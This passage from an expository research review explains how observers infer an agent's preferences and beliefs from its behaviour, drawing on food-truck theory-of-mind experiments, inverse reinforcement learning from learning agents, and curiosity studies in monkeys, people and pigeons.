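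| Favourite truck | After he walks past the Korean truck | After he sees the Lebanese truck and turns back | After he turns back, if the observer assumes he knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | 49.8% | 99.3% | 49.6% |
| Lebanese | 49.8% | under 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Korean | 0.3% | 0.7% | 49.6% |

The student's walk to the corner rules out the Korean truck as the favourite, since a student who liked it best would have had no reason to look further. Turning back rules out the Lebanese truck. That leaves the Mexican truck, which was not on campus that day. The observer is also 97% sure that the student expected to find it in the far spot.

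An observer who assumes that the student knows which trucks are on campus cannot infer that he wants Mexican food, because a student who knew there was no Mexican truck would have no way of showing that he wanted one. After the student walks past the Korean truck, this observer is 99.5% sure that he loves Lebanese food. When the student turns back, the observer has to treat the detour as a mistake.

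A little algebra shows how strong the preference must be. Going by way of the corner takes 8 steps whichever truck the student ends up at, which is 6 more than going straight to the Korean truck. Since he rejected the Lebanese truck when he saw it, the detour can only have been worthwhile because of the Mexican one. If $m$ and $k$ are what Mexican and Korean meals are worth to him, and $p$ is the probability he gave to finding the Mexican truck, then looking was the better plan only if

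$$p\,(m - k) > 6$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so he must like Mexican food at least 6 more than Korean. For a softmax agent this is very likely rather than certain, since it sometimes takes the worse option. A longer detour would raise this minimum.

### What people infer from the same walk

In the first of their two experiments, Baker and colleagues tested whether people draw these inferences too. They made 78 short animations of the student, varying the trucks present, the layout of the buildings, his starting point and his path. Sixteen volunteers at MIT watched the animations, with the student's field of view marked on the screen, and rated how much he liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far spot before he set off. For the walk described above, they judged that he liked the Mexican truck best and the Lebanese one least, and that he had probably expected the Mexican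 truck to be in the far spot.

Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with the predictions of their full model and three simpler ones. The first assumed that the student knew where every truck was. The second assumed that walking took him no effort, so a detour gave no sign of how much he wanted something. The third used a weighted sum of cues, such as how far the student moved towards each truck, with the weights fitted to the ratings, and did not model his mind. The table shows the correlation of each model with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column comes from the second experiment.

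| Model | What the student likes | What he believed | Where the carts are (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Predictions from motion cues matched people's ratings of the student's beliefs as well as the full model's did, but they were the worst of all at matching ratings of what the student liked. So the belief ratings alone are poor evidence that people reason about a planning agent. The case for the full model is that it matches both sets of ratings well with the same assumptions.

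The 0.91 for what the student likes is also less impressive than it looks, because it mostly reflects differences between the seven types of scenario, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "checks the far spot and comes back". Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for single scenarios had almost no relation to people's ratings of what the student liked (a partial correlation of 0.07). People hardly varied these ratings within a type, as the model also predicted. For beliefs, the model did capture some of the differences within types.

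*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), an earlier paper on the food trucks, also tested another rival model, in which the student starts with a belief and never updates it, whatever he sees. Its correlations were 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, against 0.90 and 0.76 for the full model. It could explain why the student turned round only by giving him very strange initial beliefs.

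In the second experiment, Baker and colleagues reversed the problem by telling 176 people recruited online what the student liked and asking them to work out what he had seen. Three carts stood in three places, but the viewers could not see which cart was where. The student preferred cart A to B and B to C, and either A or B might be closed. In one scenario, he sees what is to the north, walks on to look west, then returns north to eat. Most people concluded that B was in the north and A was in the west, where it must have been closed. If he had found C in the west, he would have carried on to look for A in the east. The full model reached the same answer. An observer who assumed that the student already knew where the carts were could not reason this way.

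The model doesn't include finding something out as an explicit goal, although people readily describe the student as wanting to see what was behind the building. Baker and colleagues leave such goals to future work, but point out that information-seeking still emerges from the planning. Suppose the building had a window that the student could see the far spot through but not climb through. In some layouts, the model would predict that he goes to the window first, because it is closer than the corner. A model without beliefs could explain this only as a preference for the window.

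These correlations measure agreement with human observers. The animated student had no real preferences, so nobody could check whether the observers were right. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume others act rationally even when they don't.

### Agents that are wrong about the world

The student was uncertain but reasoned correctly from what he saw, whereas *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman) allows for agents that hold false beliefs and are also bad at sticking to plans. These agents can give a reward that is $d$ steps away only $1/(1+kd)$ of its full weight, which makes nearby temptations more attractive than distant rewards of the same size. The observer infers the agent's preferences, its beliefs, the discount rate $k$ and the softmax noise together.

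In one example, an agent passes a noodle shop that is closed and ends up at a vegetarian café. If the agent probably thought the noodle shop was open, the route is best explained by a strong liking for noodles. If it didn't think so, the route is equally likely whether it likes noodles or not. So what an observer can learn about the agent's preference depends on what the agent believed. Forty people explained the route in their own words, and the three explanations they gave most often were the three the model rated highest.

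In another example, an agent went to a doughnut shop twice and to the vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, it took a longer route that avoided a doughnut shop, as someone avoiding temptation might. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. Of 50 people, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is close to an even split. When the model did not allow for temptation, it inferred from the two doughnut shop visits that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

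Foraging animals pose a similar problem, except that the world changes while they aren't looking. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) models an animal that moves between two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint of whether any is there. The animal can press a button to open the box, which takes effort. It then gets any food inside and learns whether there was any, so pressing the button is both a pragmatic and an information-seeking action.

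Wu and colleagues simulated an animal with the wrong idea of how quickly food comes and goes. From 5,000 time steps of its behaviour and the signals it had received, they tried to recover its assumptions and how much effort its actions took. The estimates were close but not exact. The recovered animal was more optimistic about food than the original, which should have made it press the button more often, but the method compensated by overestimating the effort of pressing. When Wu and colleagues simulated an animal with the recovered settings, it closely matched the original in how often it chose actions, how long it spent in each place and how long it waited between presses.

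### Planning for information or adding a bonus

In all of these models, information is worth whatever it adds to later choices. Many other models of exploring agents give it a value of its own, by adding a bonus to the score of each option:

$$\text{score}(a) = \hat{r}(a) + w\,u(a)$$

In an upper-confidence rule, $\hat{r}(a)$ is the agent's current estimate of the reward and $u(a)$ measures how uncertain that estimate is. Uncertainty falls each time the agent tries the option, so the bonus shrinks. The weight $w$ sets how much reward the agent will give up to learn. Other rules use the expected gain in information for $u(a)$. *RLAF* (2025) uses this approach to train AI agents that see only part of their surroundings, rewarding them for actions that should reduce the uncertainty in their belief state.

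A bonus takes much less computation than a full plan, but the two can lead to different behaviour. A student who likes Korean food best gains nothing by checking the far spot, so a planning model predicts that he never goes there, while a model with a large enough bonus predicts that he does. In a full plan, information also becomes less valuable as the last choice approaches, whereas the bonus in a basic upper-confidence rule doesn't depend on how many choices remain.

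Like the bonus models, active inference adds a term for information, splitting the value of an action into extrinsic and epistemic parts. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* argues for the extra term with a maze in which a cue in the bottom arm shows which top arm holds the reward. Each step in the reward arm gives 1,000, each step in the punishment arm gives −1,000, and the agent has two moves. An active inference agent visits the cue first and then collects a certain 1,000. The paper's reward-maximising agent expects an average reward of 0 everywhere, so it makes its first move at random.

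But that reward-maximising agent looks only one move ahead. A planner that considers both moves would value staying in the middle and then guessing at 0 on average, and visiting the cue first at 1,000. Trying a top arm at random is also worth 1,000 on average, since the agent ends with 2,000 if it guesses right and 0 if it has to switch arms. The planner therefore always makes an informative first move, but is indifferent between visiting the cue and trying an arm. In this maze, the active inference agent differs from the planner in its dislike of risk, which people share.

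The paper shows that the reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like the active inference agent if the designer adds a penalty of 1 for staying in the middle and raises the punishment from 1,000 to 1,001. An observer who sees an agent visit the cue therefore can't tell whether the agent has a built-in preference for information or rewards that differ by one part in a thousand.

The same problem is worse when the observer has to infer $w$ as well as the reward. Go back to the student and suppose that seeing the far spot gives him a bonus of $w$. Then looking is his better plan if

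$$p\,(m-k) + w > 6$$

With no bonus, he must like Mexican food at least 6 more than Korean. With a bonus of 4, a difference of 2 is enough, and with a bonus above 6, the walk implies no preference for Mexican food. An observer who is free to choose the bonus $w$ can therefore explain the walk equally well by any mixture of food preference and curiosity that adds up to at least 6.

Setting $w$ to zero, as the food-truck model does, removes the ambiguity by assumption. If the student was only curious about what was parked there, that model will wrongly infer that he loves Mexican food. More data can help, because the bonus disappears once there is nothing left to learn, while the agent's preferences stay the same. On a day when the student can see both spots from his office, his choice would show his preferences without any bonus.

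Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) compare active inference with reinforcement learning (training agents by reward) in *Active inference*. They note that most reinforcement-learning methods need a setting that weighs reward against the agent's own motivation to explore. Active inference has no such setting, but they concede that the precision of the agent's priors plays a similar role. Preferences are among those priors, so an agent that very sharply prefers some outcomes has a large extrinsic term and explores less. The weight between reward and exploration is therefore part of the strength of the preferences, which is what an observer wants to infer.

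Sajid and colleagues also removed all reward from a small grid world. Their active inference agent still explored to learn about its surroundings, as did a reinforcement-learning agent that tracked its uncertainty. A method that always explains behaviour by a reward would presumably have inferred a reward for these agents too.

### The cost of inferring beliefs

Planning under uncertainty takes a lot of computation, and inference needs a separate plan for each reward function the observer considers. The 2011 food-truck model allowed seven levels of liking for each of three trucks, which makes 343 planning problems for one small campus. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, in the worst case, the computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the number of continuous quantities the agent has to track, whatever the algorithm. The probabilities that make up a belief are such quantities.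 If they vary in steps of 10 percentage points, there are 66 possible beliefs about what is in the student's far spot. In the second experiment, the carts could be arranged in 24 ways, counting which were open, so the same steps give about 93 million possible beliefs.

Baker and colleagues therefore used approximate solvers, which can now handle problems with millions of states, and they don't claim that people carry out the full calculation. An observer might instead guess the agent's desires from its whole path, then use them to work out what it must have believed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes another difficulty: an agent with a partial view has a continuum of possible policies. One earlier method avoided this problem by checking the agent's choices only at a finite number of beliefs that appeared in the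 record.

Methods that don't infer beliefs can work on a far larger scale, so it is very tempting to leave beliefs out. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters.

### Wrong assumptions about the agent

A model that includes the agent's beliefs can still be wrong about how the agent forms them. *More Than Irrational*, by Zhu, Katt and Kaski, simulated agents that forget. Each agent had to look at an object, such as a ball, in the bottom room of a maze and then walk to the end of the maze that matched it. At every step, the agent might lose each memory of having seen the object. An agent with perfect memory looked once and left. At a 40% risk of forgetting, the agent looked several times before leaving, and at 70% it went back down to check again if it had forgotten the object. An agent that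 forgot everything immediately guessed without looking.

An observer who assumes the agent has perfect memory can explain the second trip only as noise or a liking for the room, because an agent that is already certain gains nothing by looking again. The agent that guesses is just as misleading, because it seems not to care which end it reaches.

Zhu and colleagues could recover how forgetful an agent was from about 100 steps, although for a while their method could not distinguish a 40% risk of forgetting from a 60% risk, since the two can lead to similar actions. Both this test and the foraging one used simulated agents of the kind the method assumed. They show that the method works when the observer assumes the right family of agents, which is the hardest thing to know about a real animal or person.

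Models of this kind can make large errors when the agent gathers information inefficiently, as in five of the 78 food-truck scenarios. In these, the student went round the building the long way when a shorter way would have shown him the same thing, which no combination of beliefs and desires makes rational. The 2017 analysis left these scenarios out, and in the 2011 paper they account for most of the model's largest errors. These models also assume that the agent has already worked out its plan, which isn't true of one that is still improving its strategy while the observer watches.

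### Different minds that act alike

Even with the right model, an observer can't tell some beliefs and desires apart. In the student's case, the decision to look depended only on the product $p\,(m-k)$. This product is 9 for a student who is 90% sure of finding the Mexican truck and likes it 10 more than the Korean one, and also for a student who gives it a 30% chance and likes it 30 more. Both walk to the corner with the same probability, and both turn back when they see the Lebanese truck. Watching more of these walks therefore leaves the odds between the two explanations at their prior value.

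Baker and colleagues illustrated this in 2011 with Harold, who walks across campus to a library that turns out to be closed. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that he tried anyway. Context can change how likely each explanation is. The second explanation is more plausible at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday, and if Harold is carrying a book due the next day, he may only have come to return it.

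The observer could break the tie by changing what the agent has to give up or what it can see. Observing more of the same behaviour isn't enough, and there are now exact results on how much an observer can learn from it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an AI system that chooses between two treatments. The system knows exactly how each one works in ordinary patients, and the observer has seen the same results. Treatment 1 succeeds in 60% of these patients and treatment 0 in 40%, so the system's choice for them is easy to predict.

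Now the system has to treat patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree on everything about ordinary patients, including how often each blood pressure occurs with each outcome. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 0 works for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. The system could have learned either model, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will rank higher for the new patients.

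Their theorem gives the conditions under which an observer can rule out a decision in the new situation. In this example, the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if two frequencies among ordinary patients added up to more than 1. One is how often patients have the healthy blood pressure and do well on treatment 1, and the other is how often they have it and do badly on treatment 0. Only 40% of ordinary patients have that blood pressure, so the sum can't exceed 0.8 whatever the treatments do. The observer does learn that the advantage the system sees in treatment 1 must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, but either choice is possible within that range. Predictions improve when the new situation was already common in the record.

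These limits apply even though Bellot and colleagues treat the outcome the system maximises as observed and only its beliefs about the world as unknown. Someone inferring a goal from behaviour has to infer both the goal and the beliefs. The bounds also require a record in which the system sometimes takes each of the available decisions. A system that always did what it thought best would not produce such a record, but Bellot and colleagues suggest that the condition may be reasonable if the system explores for some time before settling on a course of action.

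## What does exploration reveal while an agent is still learning?

The student looking for a food truck had to find out where the trucks were but already knew which food he liked, whereas the newcomer with two cafés was still learning that too. Yet most inverse reinforcement learning methods, which infer a reward function from behaviour, assume a stationary demonstrator, meaning one whose way of choosing never changes.

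### Early choices treated as informed ones

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, measured how this assumption affects an observer's estimates. They used a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options of unknown payoff, as the newcomer does with the two cafés. In their simulations, each of four slot machines paid 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and at the start every probability was equally likely. An observer saw a simulated player choose five times but never saw what the machines paid.

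Chan and colleagues compared an observer who knew the player's learning rule with one who assumed that the player already knew the best machine and picked it except for occasional random slips. The table converts their results from logarithms into factors. A factor of 2 means that watching the player doubled the probability the observer gave to the true payoffs, and a factor below 1 means that watching lowered it.

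| How the player chooses | Observer knows the rule | Observer assumes an informed player |
|---|---|---|
| Stays after a win, switches at random after a loss | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Plans ahead, giving information its full value (the Gittins index) | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Picks the best average so far, but a random machine 10% of the time | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Adds a bonus for uncertainty, with softmax noise | 1.03 | 0.7 |
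| Picks each machine with the probability that it is the best (Thompson sampling) | 1.02 | 0.8 |

For three of the five learners, the observer who wrongly assumed the player was informed ended up further from the truth than before the first choice. When the player was informed, the same assumption gave a factor of 4.7, so the method works in that case. It fails on learners because the observer, like Nora on the newcomer's first day, mistakes a trial for an informed choice.

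An agent's earliest behaviour most misleads an observer who assumes the agent isn't learning. In Giles and Chan (2020), *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, a simulated agent moved around a 25-square grid that had a hole and two squares with rewards of unknown size. There were 25 possible reward functions, so guessing would give the true one a probability of 4%. After 181 runs by a learning agent, an observer who assumed its policy was fixed gave the true function a probability barely above 4%. When Giles and Chan scored the runs one at a time, this observer did worst on the earliest and improved as the agent settled into the behaviour the observer expected. They see this as a good reason for the common practice of letting people practise a task before recording them. But unrecorded practice also hides how people learned the task.

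### What a change of mind gives away

Giles and Chan model the learner as an agent with a table that estimates how good each action is in each situation. All the estimates start at zero. The agent picks actions by the softmax rule and updates the estimates after each run. The observer goes through the runs in order. For each reward function still under consideration, the observer calculates what an agent with those rewards would have learned by that point, and how likely that agent would then have been to behave as the learner did.

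Their smallest example has two buttons. Button A usually gives an apple and button B a banana, but the machine swaps the fruit with some probability. The observer sees two presses and the fruit that came out, and wants to know which fruit the agent prefers. Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 to the agent and the other −1, and $\beta = 1$.

If the machine never swaps the fruit, an agent that understands the machine and likes apples presses A 88% of the time. After two presses of A, the observer is 98% sure that the agent likes apples. If the machine swaps the fruit 40% of the time, the buttons do nearly the same thing, and the agent presses A only 60% of the time. The observer is then 69% sure after two presses of A and 50% sure after one press of each button. At a swap rate of 50%, the observer learns nothing from the presses.

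A learner's first press also reveals nothing about its preference, because it presses at random. If an apple comes out, the learner takes this as its estimate of what the button does. It then presses the same button again 73% of the time if it likes apples and 27% of the time if it doesn't. Whether or not it repeats the press, the observer becomes 73% sure of its preference, however unreliable the buttons are. The learner therefore reveals less than the informed agent when the machine is reliable and more when it is not.

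Giles and Chan also built an environment with four possible reward functions, chosen so that an informed agent would behave identically under all of them. Watching such an agent for 500 runs did not help the observer identify the true reward function. When the observer watched a fairly consistent learner instead, the probability it assigned to the true reward function rose to nearly 1. Watching an agent learn can therefore help an observer distinguish some explanations that would fit a settled agent's behavior equally well.

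This advantage doesn't always appear. On the grid, the learner could reveal more than the informed agent when choices were noisy ($\beta = 2$), but the informed agent revealed more when they were consistent ($\beta = 10$). In randomly generated environments, a single run by a learner carried less information than one by an informed agent, but 200 runs carried more in total. Giles and Chan explain that an informed agent repeatedly and clearly shows the best course of action, while a learner shows, less clearly, how much it liked each of the many things it tried. All of these comparisons use simulated agents and an observer who knows the learning rule.

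### Reading a payoff from the moment an option is dropped

One player in the table stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss, so an observer can infer every payoff except the last from the choices alone. This is a poor strategy because the player keeps abandoning good machines, but the player's choices revealed as much as those of the player who planned ahead.

More careful learners average many results before they give up on an option, so one switch says less. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, found that the time they take to give up is still informative. One of their learners follows a rule called successive elimination. In each round it tries every remaining option once, and each try pays something between 0 and 1. After $n$ rounds it compares the averages, allowing each one a margin of error

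$$w_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

where $T$ is the total number of choices it will make. It drops any option whose average is at least $2w_n$ below the leader's. Once only one option is left, it chooses that one every time.

The observer sees the choices but no payoffs. To estimate how much worse a dropped option is than the best one, the observer counts the rounds $n$ before it disappeared and computes

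$$\hat\Delta = 2w_n = 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

Suppose the learner makes 10,000 choices among three options, dropping one after 100 rounds and another after 400. The estimated gaps are 0.86 and 0.43.

The option that lasted 400 rounds shows why this works. After round 399, its average must have been less than 0.4297 behind the leader's, or the learner would have dropped it then. After round 400, it must have been at least 0.4292 behind. One more try of each option can change the difference between the averages by at most 0.005. The observer can therefore infer, without seeing any payoffs, that the learner measured a gap between 0.429 and 0.435.

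The learner's measured gap differs slightly from the true gap because chance affects its averages. After 400 tries of each option, this error has a standard deviation of at most about 0.035. An observer who saw every payoff would face the same error, so an observer who sees only the choices loses very little information here.

How long an agent keeps trying an option is informative because a small difference takes longer to establish than a large one. The margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the agent keeps trying an option that is half as far behind for four times as many rounds.

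Guo and colleagues adapt the idea to a learner that never permanently drops an option. It follows an upper-confidence rule, choosing the option with the highest score, which is the option's average plus its margin. The observer finds the last time the learner tried the weaker option before going back to its favourite. The two scores must have been almost equal then, so the gap between the averages was about the difference between the margins. If the learner had tried the weaker option 100 times and the favourite 6,000 times, again with 10,000 choices in all, the margins were 0.43 and 0.06 and the gap was about 0.37.

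Guo and colleagues proved that no observer can reliably get the error in its estimate of an option's reward below a fixed fraction of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the learner tried that option. A learner that wastes few choices tries bad options only about $\ln T$ times in $T$ choices, so the observer's estimates for those options improve very slowly as the record grows. With two options, the observer's squared error is inversely proportional to the total reward the learner gave up by exploring.

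The estimate also works only if the learner dropped the option because of its payoffs. Guo and colleagues give the counterexample of a learner that tries options at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to the one with the best average. Its final choice shows which option did best, but the time it stops exploring is set in advance, so an observer who applied the elimination formula would compute a gap unrelated to the payoffs.

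### Learners whose choices build on one another

In a bandit problem, a choice affects what the agent knows but not which options it faces next. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) study tasks in which each action changes the situation, as in a board game. They assume that the learner improves by working out how much reward each action would lead to if it otherwise kept to its current behaviour, and then choosing by the softmax rule on those values. The logarithms of the learner's new choice probabilities therefore reveal the values, apart from a constant for each situation.

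The observer can use two successive stages of the learner's behaviour to infer a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. To do this, the observer must know exactly how the learner behaves at both stages, how the environment responds to actions, and how noisy and far-sighted the learner is.

Jacq and colleagues gave the observer the wrong noise setting and only samples of the learner's behaviour. They then trained a new agent on the rewards the observer inferred. On a grid, the new agent scored higher than the original learner for three of the four learning methods tested, including one that didn't follow the rule the observer assumed. For the fourth, Q-learning, a standard method that updates its estimates after each step, the new agent scored 3.65 and the learner 3.99, a difference well within the variation between runs.

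They also observed four simulated robots learning to move, then trained new agents on the inferred rewards. They scored these agents on a scale where 0 was the robot's first observed performance and 1 its last. For three of the robots, the new agents scored between 1.40 and 1.54, better than the learners they came from. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the score was −0.99. Jacq and colleagues suggest that Hopper often fell over early in training, and that their method therefore inferred a reward for lying on the ground. If so, this is much the same mistake as Nora's, because what a beginner did often was treated as what the beginner wanted.

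Nora wanted to know what the newcomer had hoped for and what they found. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, try to answer both questions by recovering the true rewards and how the agent's beliefs changed as it learned. In their setting, the options have features that vary from one choice to the next, and the agent learns how much each feature matters. One version of their method assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The other assumes only that the beliefs change smoothly, and it recovers those beliefs but not the true rewards.

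Hüyük and colleagues applied the smooth version to American records of which patients received donated livers between 1995 and 2020. It estimated that two blood measures, creatinine and INR, mattered little in 2000 and then became more important. They lost some of that importance towards the end of the decade and regained it from 2015. A scoring system that relies heavily on both came into use in 2002, exceptions to it became more common over time, and exceptions were capped in 2015. The method used no information about these events.

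This is good evidence that the method can find real changes in behaviour, but weaker evidence that it found learning, since doctors can follow a new guideline without changing their beliefs. Hüyük and colleagues say that the method doesn't identify an agent's real intentions.

### Assuming the wrong kind of learner

All of these results depend on a model of how the agent learns, and an observer with the wrong model can be misled as badly as one who ignores learning. Chan and colleagues showed this with a robot that saw which machine the player intended to choose, then decided which one to play. They trained the robot to help one kind of player, then paired it with other kinds.

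One player usually chose the option with the best average reward so far, but sometimes slipped and chose at random. A robot trained on that rule raised the total reward over 50 choices by 2.13. A robot that expected Thompson sampling lowered it by 2.18, and one that expected an informed player lowered it by 3.95. Wrong assumptions about the player did not always reduce the reward, since the robot trained on the averaging player also helped the other learners, except the one who already planned ahead very well.

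Hüyük and colleagues included a simulated agent that learned nothing until a certain moment and then everything at once. The Bayesian version of their method, which assumes gradual learning from results, had an average error of 0.234 in recovering this agent's beliefs, about the same as the 0.238 from giving every feature equal weight. The version that assumed only smooth change had an error of 0.150, even though the change was sudden. They also tried dropping assumptions about how the agent changes, by splitting records into five parts and analysing each as if the agent were stationary. This usually gave a larger error than a single stationary analysis, because each part had less data.

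Smaller mistakes about how the agent learns can be harmless. Giles and Chan varied a setting from 0 to 1 that controls how much the learner relies on the rewards it went on to collect rather than its own earlier estimates. When the true setting was 0.5, an observer who assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%, five times the starting value. With Guo and colleagues' formula, an observer who knows that the learner eliminates options, but not how wide its margins are, can still tell that one gap is twice the other, though not that the gaps are 0.86 and 0.43.

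### Knowing less about the learner

Much of the later work tries to reduce what the observer has to know. An earlier method, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), gave the observer the parameters of the learner's policy at each stage. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the learner's states and actions, but assumes that the learner updates in small steps of a known size. *IBCB* (2024) covers bandit learners that update in batches, whether or not they choose at random.

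In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer when it knows only that the learner's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The observer can identify the best action by guessing each time that it is whatever the learner did last. In general, the observer can't infer anything more, because a learner that always picks the same option may consider the others worthless or exactly as good.

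An observer can infer much more if the learner's estimates approach the truth and it chooses by a softmax rule with a known $\beta$. The observer can then recover the size of each preference from the logarithm of how often the learner has chosen each option. Nora used the same calculation when she underestimated the newcomer's preference for café A, but it works if the record is long enough. Over a thousand lunches, a softmax newcomer with $\beta = 1$ would return to B about seven times by chance, and Nora's estimate would be about 4.9 instead of 2.2, close to the true lead of 5. The early exploration would have too little effect to matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove their result for tasks with changing situations as well as for simple repeated choices.

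In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), Petriconi, Menet and Vernade instead try to recover what the learner believes at each moment. They consider learners that choose at random, with probabilities that depend on how good each option seems and how uncertain the learner is about it. The observer doesn't need to know exactly how the learner sets these probabilities, provided that its rule is close to a known reference rule. The observer can calculate the learner's uncertainty by counting how often the learner has tried each option, given the learner's initial uncertainty and how variable the payoffs are. The observer also has to estimate the choice probabilities, for instance from several choices made before the learner updates.

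Once a learner has settled on one of two options, its choices show which one it prefers but no longer show by how much. Suppose its uncertainty, as a standard deviation, is 0.1 for its favourite and 0.3 for the other option. Under one of the reference rules, a learner that picks its favourite 90% of the time believes that option is better by 0.51. At 99% the believed gap is 0.93, and at 99.9% it is 1.24. An observer would need hundreds of choices to tell 99% from 99.9%, and the learner's beliefs would have changed by then. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the learner picked something other than its favourite and both options still had a reasonable chance of being picked.

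## Are curiosity and checking goals in themselves?

Most of the learners in the bandit problems explore because what they learn raises their later rewards. Some agents may also want information for its own sake. Nora mistook an attempt to learn for a preference, and an observer who treats all of these agents' exploration as a means to something else makes the opposite mistake. When a search has no further use, this observer has to explain it as an error or as a preference the agent doesn't have.

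Researchers can test for curiosity by offering information that can't change the outcome. An agent that seeks information only because it is useful should be indifferent to this information and should never give up anything to get it.

### News that changes nothing

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, ran this test with two macaque monkeys. On each trial a monkey looked at one of two coloured targets, waited a few seconds and got a large or a small drink of water. The two sizes were equally likely whichever target it chose. After it chose one colour, a shape appeared that indicated the size of the drink, while after the other colour the shape was random. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other chose it almost always.

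The monkeys might have used the advance information to prepare for the water, for instance by tensing their cheeks to enjoy it more. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a version in which an informative shape always appeared well before the water, and the monkeys' choice only affected whether the shape appeared immediately or after a delay. Both monkeys still preferred to see it immediately. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices too. An observer who recorded only the colours would have inferred that the monkeys liked one colour and later came to prefer the other.

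Getting the information in these experiments didn't reduce the reward, so even a slight preference could have decided the choice. In a later experiment, according to the University of Rochester, monkeys accepted gambles with about 25% less water in order to learn the result without waiting.

People also pay for information they cannot use, though they pay less. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, gave 40 people a series of lotteries that were equally likely to pay 20 cents or nothing. While waiting for each result, participants chose one of two sets of five cards and watched the cards turn over. In one set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss. The other set was random. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted only from a win. Participants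 knew that their choice of cards did not affect the lottery.

Participants chose the informative set on 44% of trials and gave up 2.9% of their possible winnings for it. Someone who always chose it would have given up about 11%. When the informative set was free, they chose it far more than half the time, and some still paid for it when it cost 5 cents. Their preference stayed about the same over seven rounds of the task, so it is unlikely to have been a misunderstanding that practice would have corrected.

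Bennett and colleagues then fitted two models to these choices. A model that valued information only for its usefulness underestimated how often every participant would choose information. A model that also gave each participant their own penalty for time spent in uncertainty fitted 37 of the 40 better. In a second experiment, 40 new participants chose the informative set somewhat more often when the cards turned over faster, as they would if they disliked waiting in doubt. The speed of the cards affected their choices much less than price did.

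*When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people would accept pain, rather than the loss of a few cents, to get information. Forty people watched flips of a coin whose two sides had different colours, each standing for a different prize. They could accept a burst of heat on the forearm to learn which colour stood for which prize. If they declined, they saw the coin land but never learned what they had won on that flip. The prize went into their total either way. The researchers set the heat for each person, at an average of 38°C for low pain and 46°C for high pain. Participants accepted even high pain on nearly half the trials, and they accepted pain more often when the prizes were larger or differed more in value. But people who scored higher on a curiosity questionnaire did not accept pain more often.

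### What pigeons give up for a signal

Pigeons accept a much larger loss. Stagner and Zentall, in *Suboptimal choice behavior by pigeons*, studied birds choosing between an option that gives less food but signals its result and one that gives more food but doesn't. McDevitt, Pisklak and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice*, gave ten hungry pigeons the same kind of choice. One key led to food 20% of the time, and a coloured light showed at once whether food would come at the end of a 20-second wait. The other key led to food 50% of the time, but the colour of its light didn't predict whether food would come. When one peck was enough to choose, the birds picked the 20% key on 92% of choices, so they got food about 22% of the time instead of the 50% they could have had.

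Suppose an observer knows both chances of food, ignores the lights and uses the softmax choice rule to work out how much the birds want to eat. If $r$ is the reward from food, a 92% preference for the lean key requires

$$\beta r\,(0.2 - 0.5) = \ln\frac{0.92}{0.08} \approx 2.4$$

which makes $\beta r$ about −8. The observer concludes that hungry pigeons dislike food.

A bonus of fixed size for the information in the light, like the bonus terms in some inverse models, can't explain both of McDevitt and colleagues' results. They also tested a version in which a peck counted only after a timer had run for about 30 seconds. In that version the birds chose the lean key only 20% of the time, although the light carried the same information as before.

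McDevitt and colleagues explain the reversal with their "signal for good news" model. A light that has always preceded food becomes rewarding in itself because it signals a shorter wait for food, and it is especially rewarding when food was uncertain. The longer the bird spends choosing, the less this reward matters compared with the difference in food. The model has no free parameters, and it predicted the reversal in advance. In a second experiment with an 8-second wait, birds chose the lean key 96% of the time when the timer averaged 1.7 seconds and 6% when it averaged 35 seconds.

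### Knowledge or good news?

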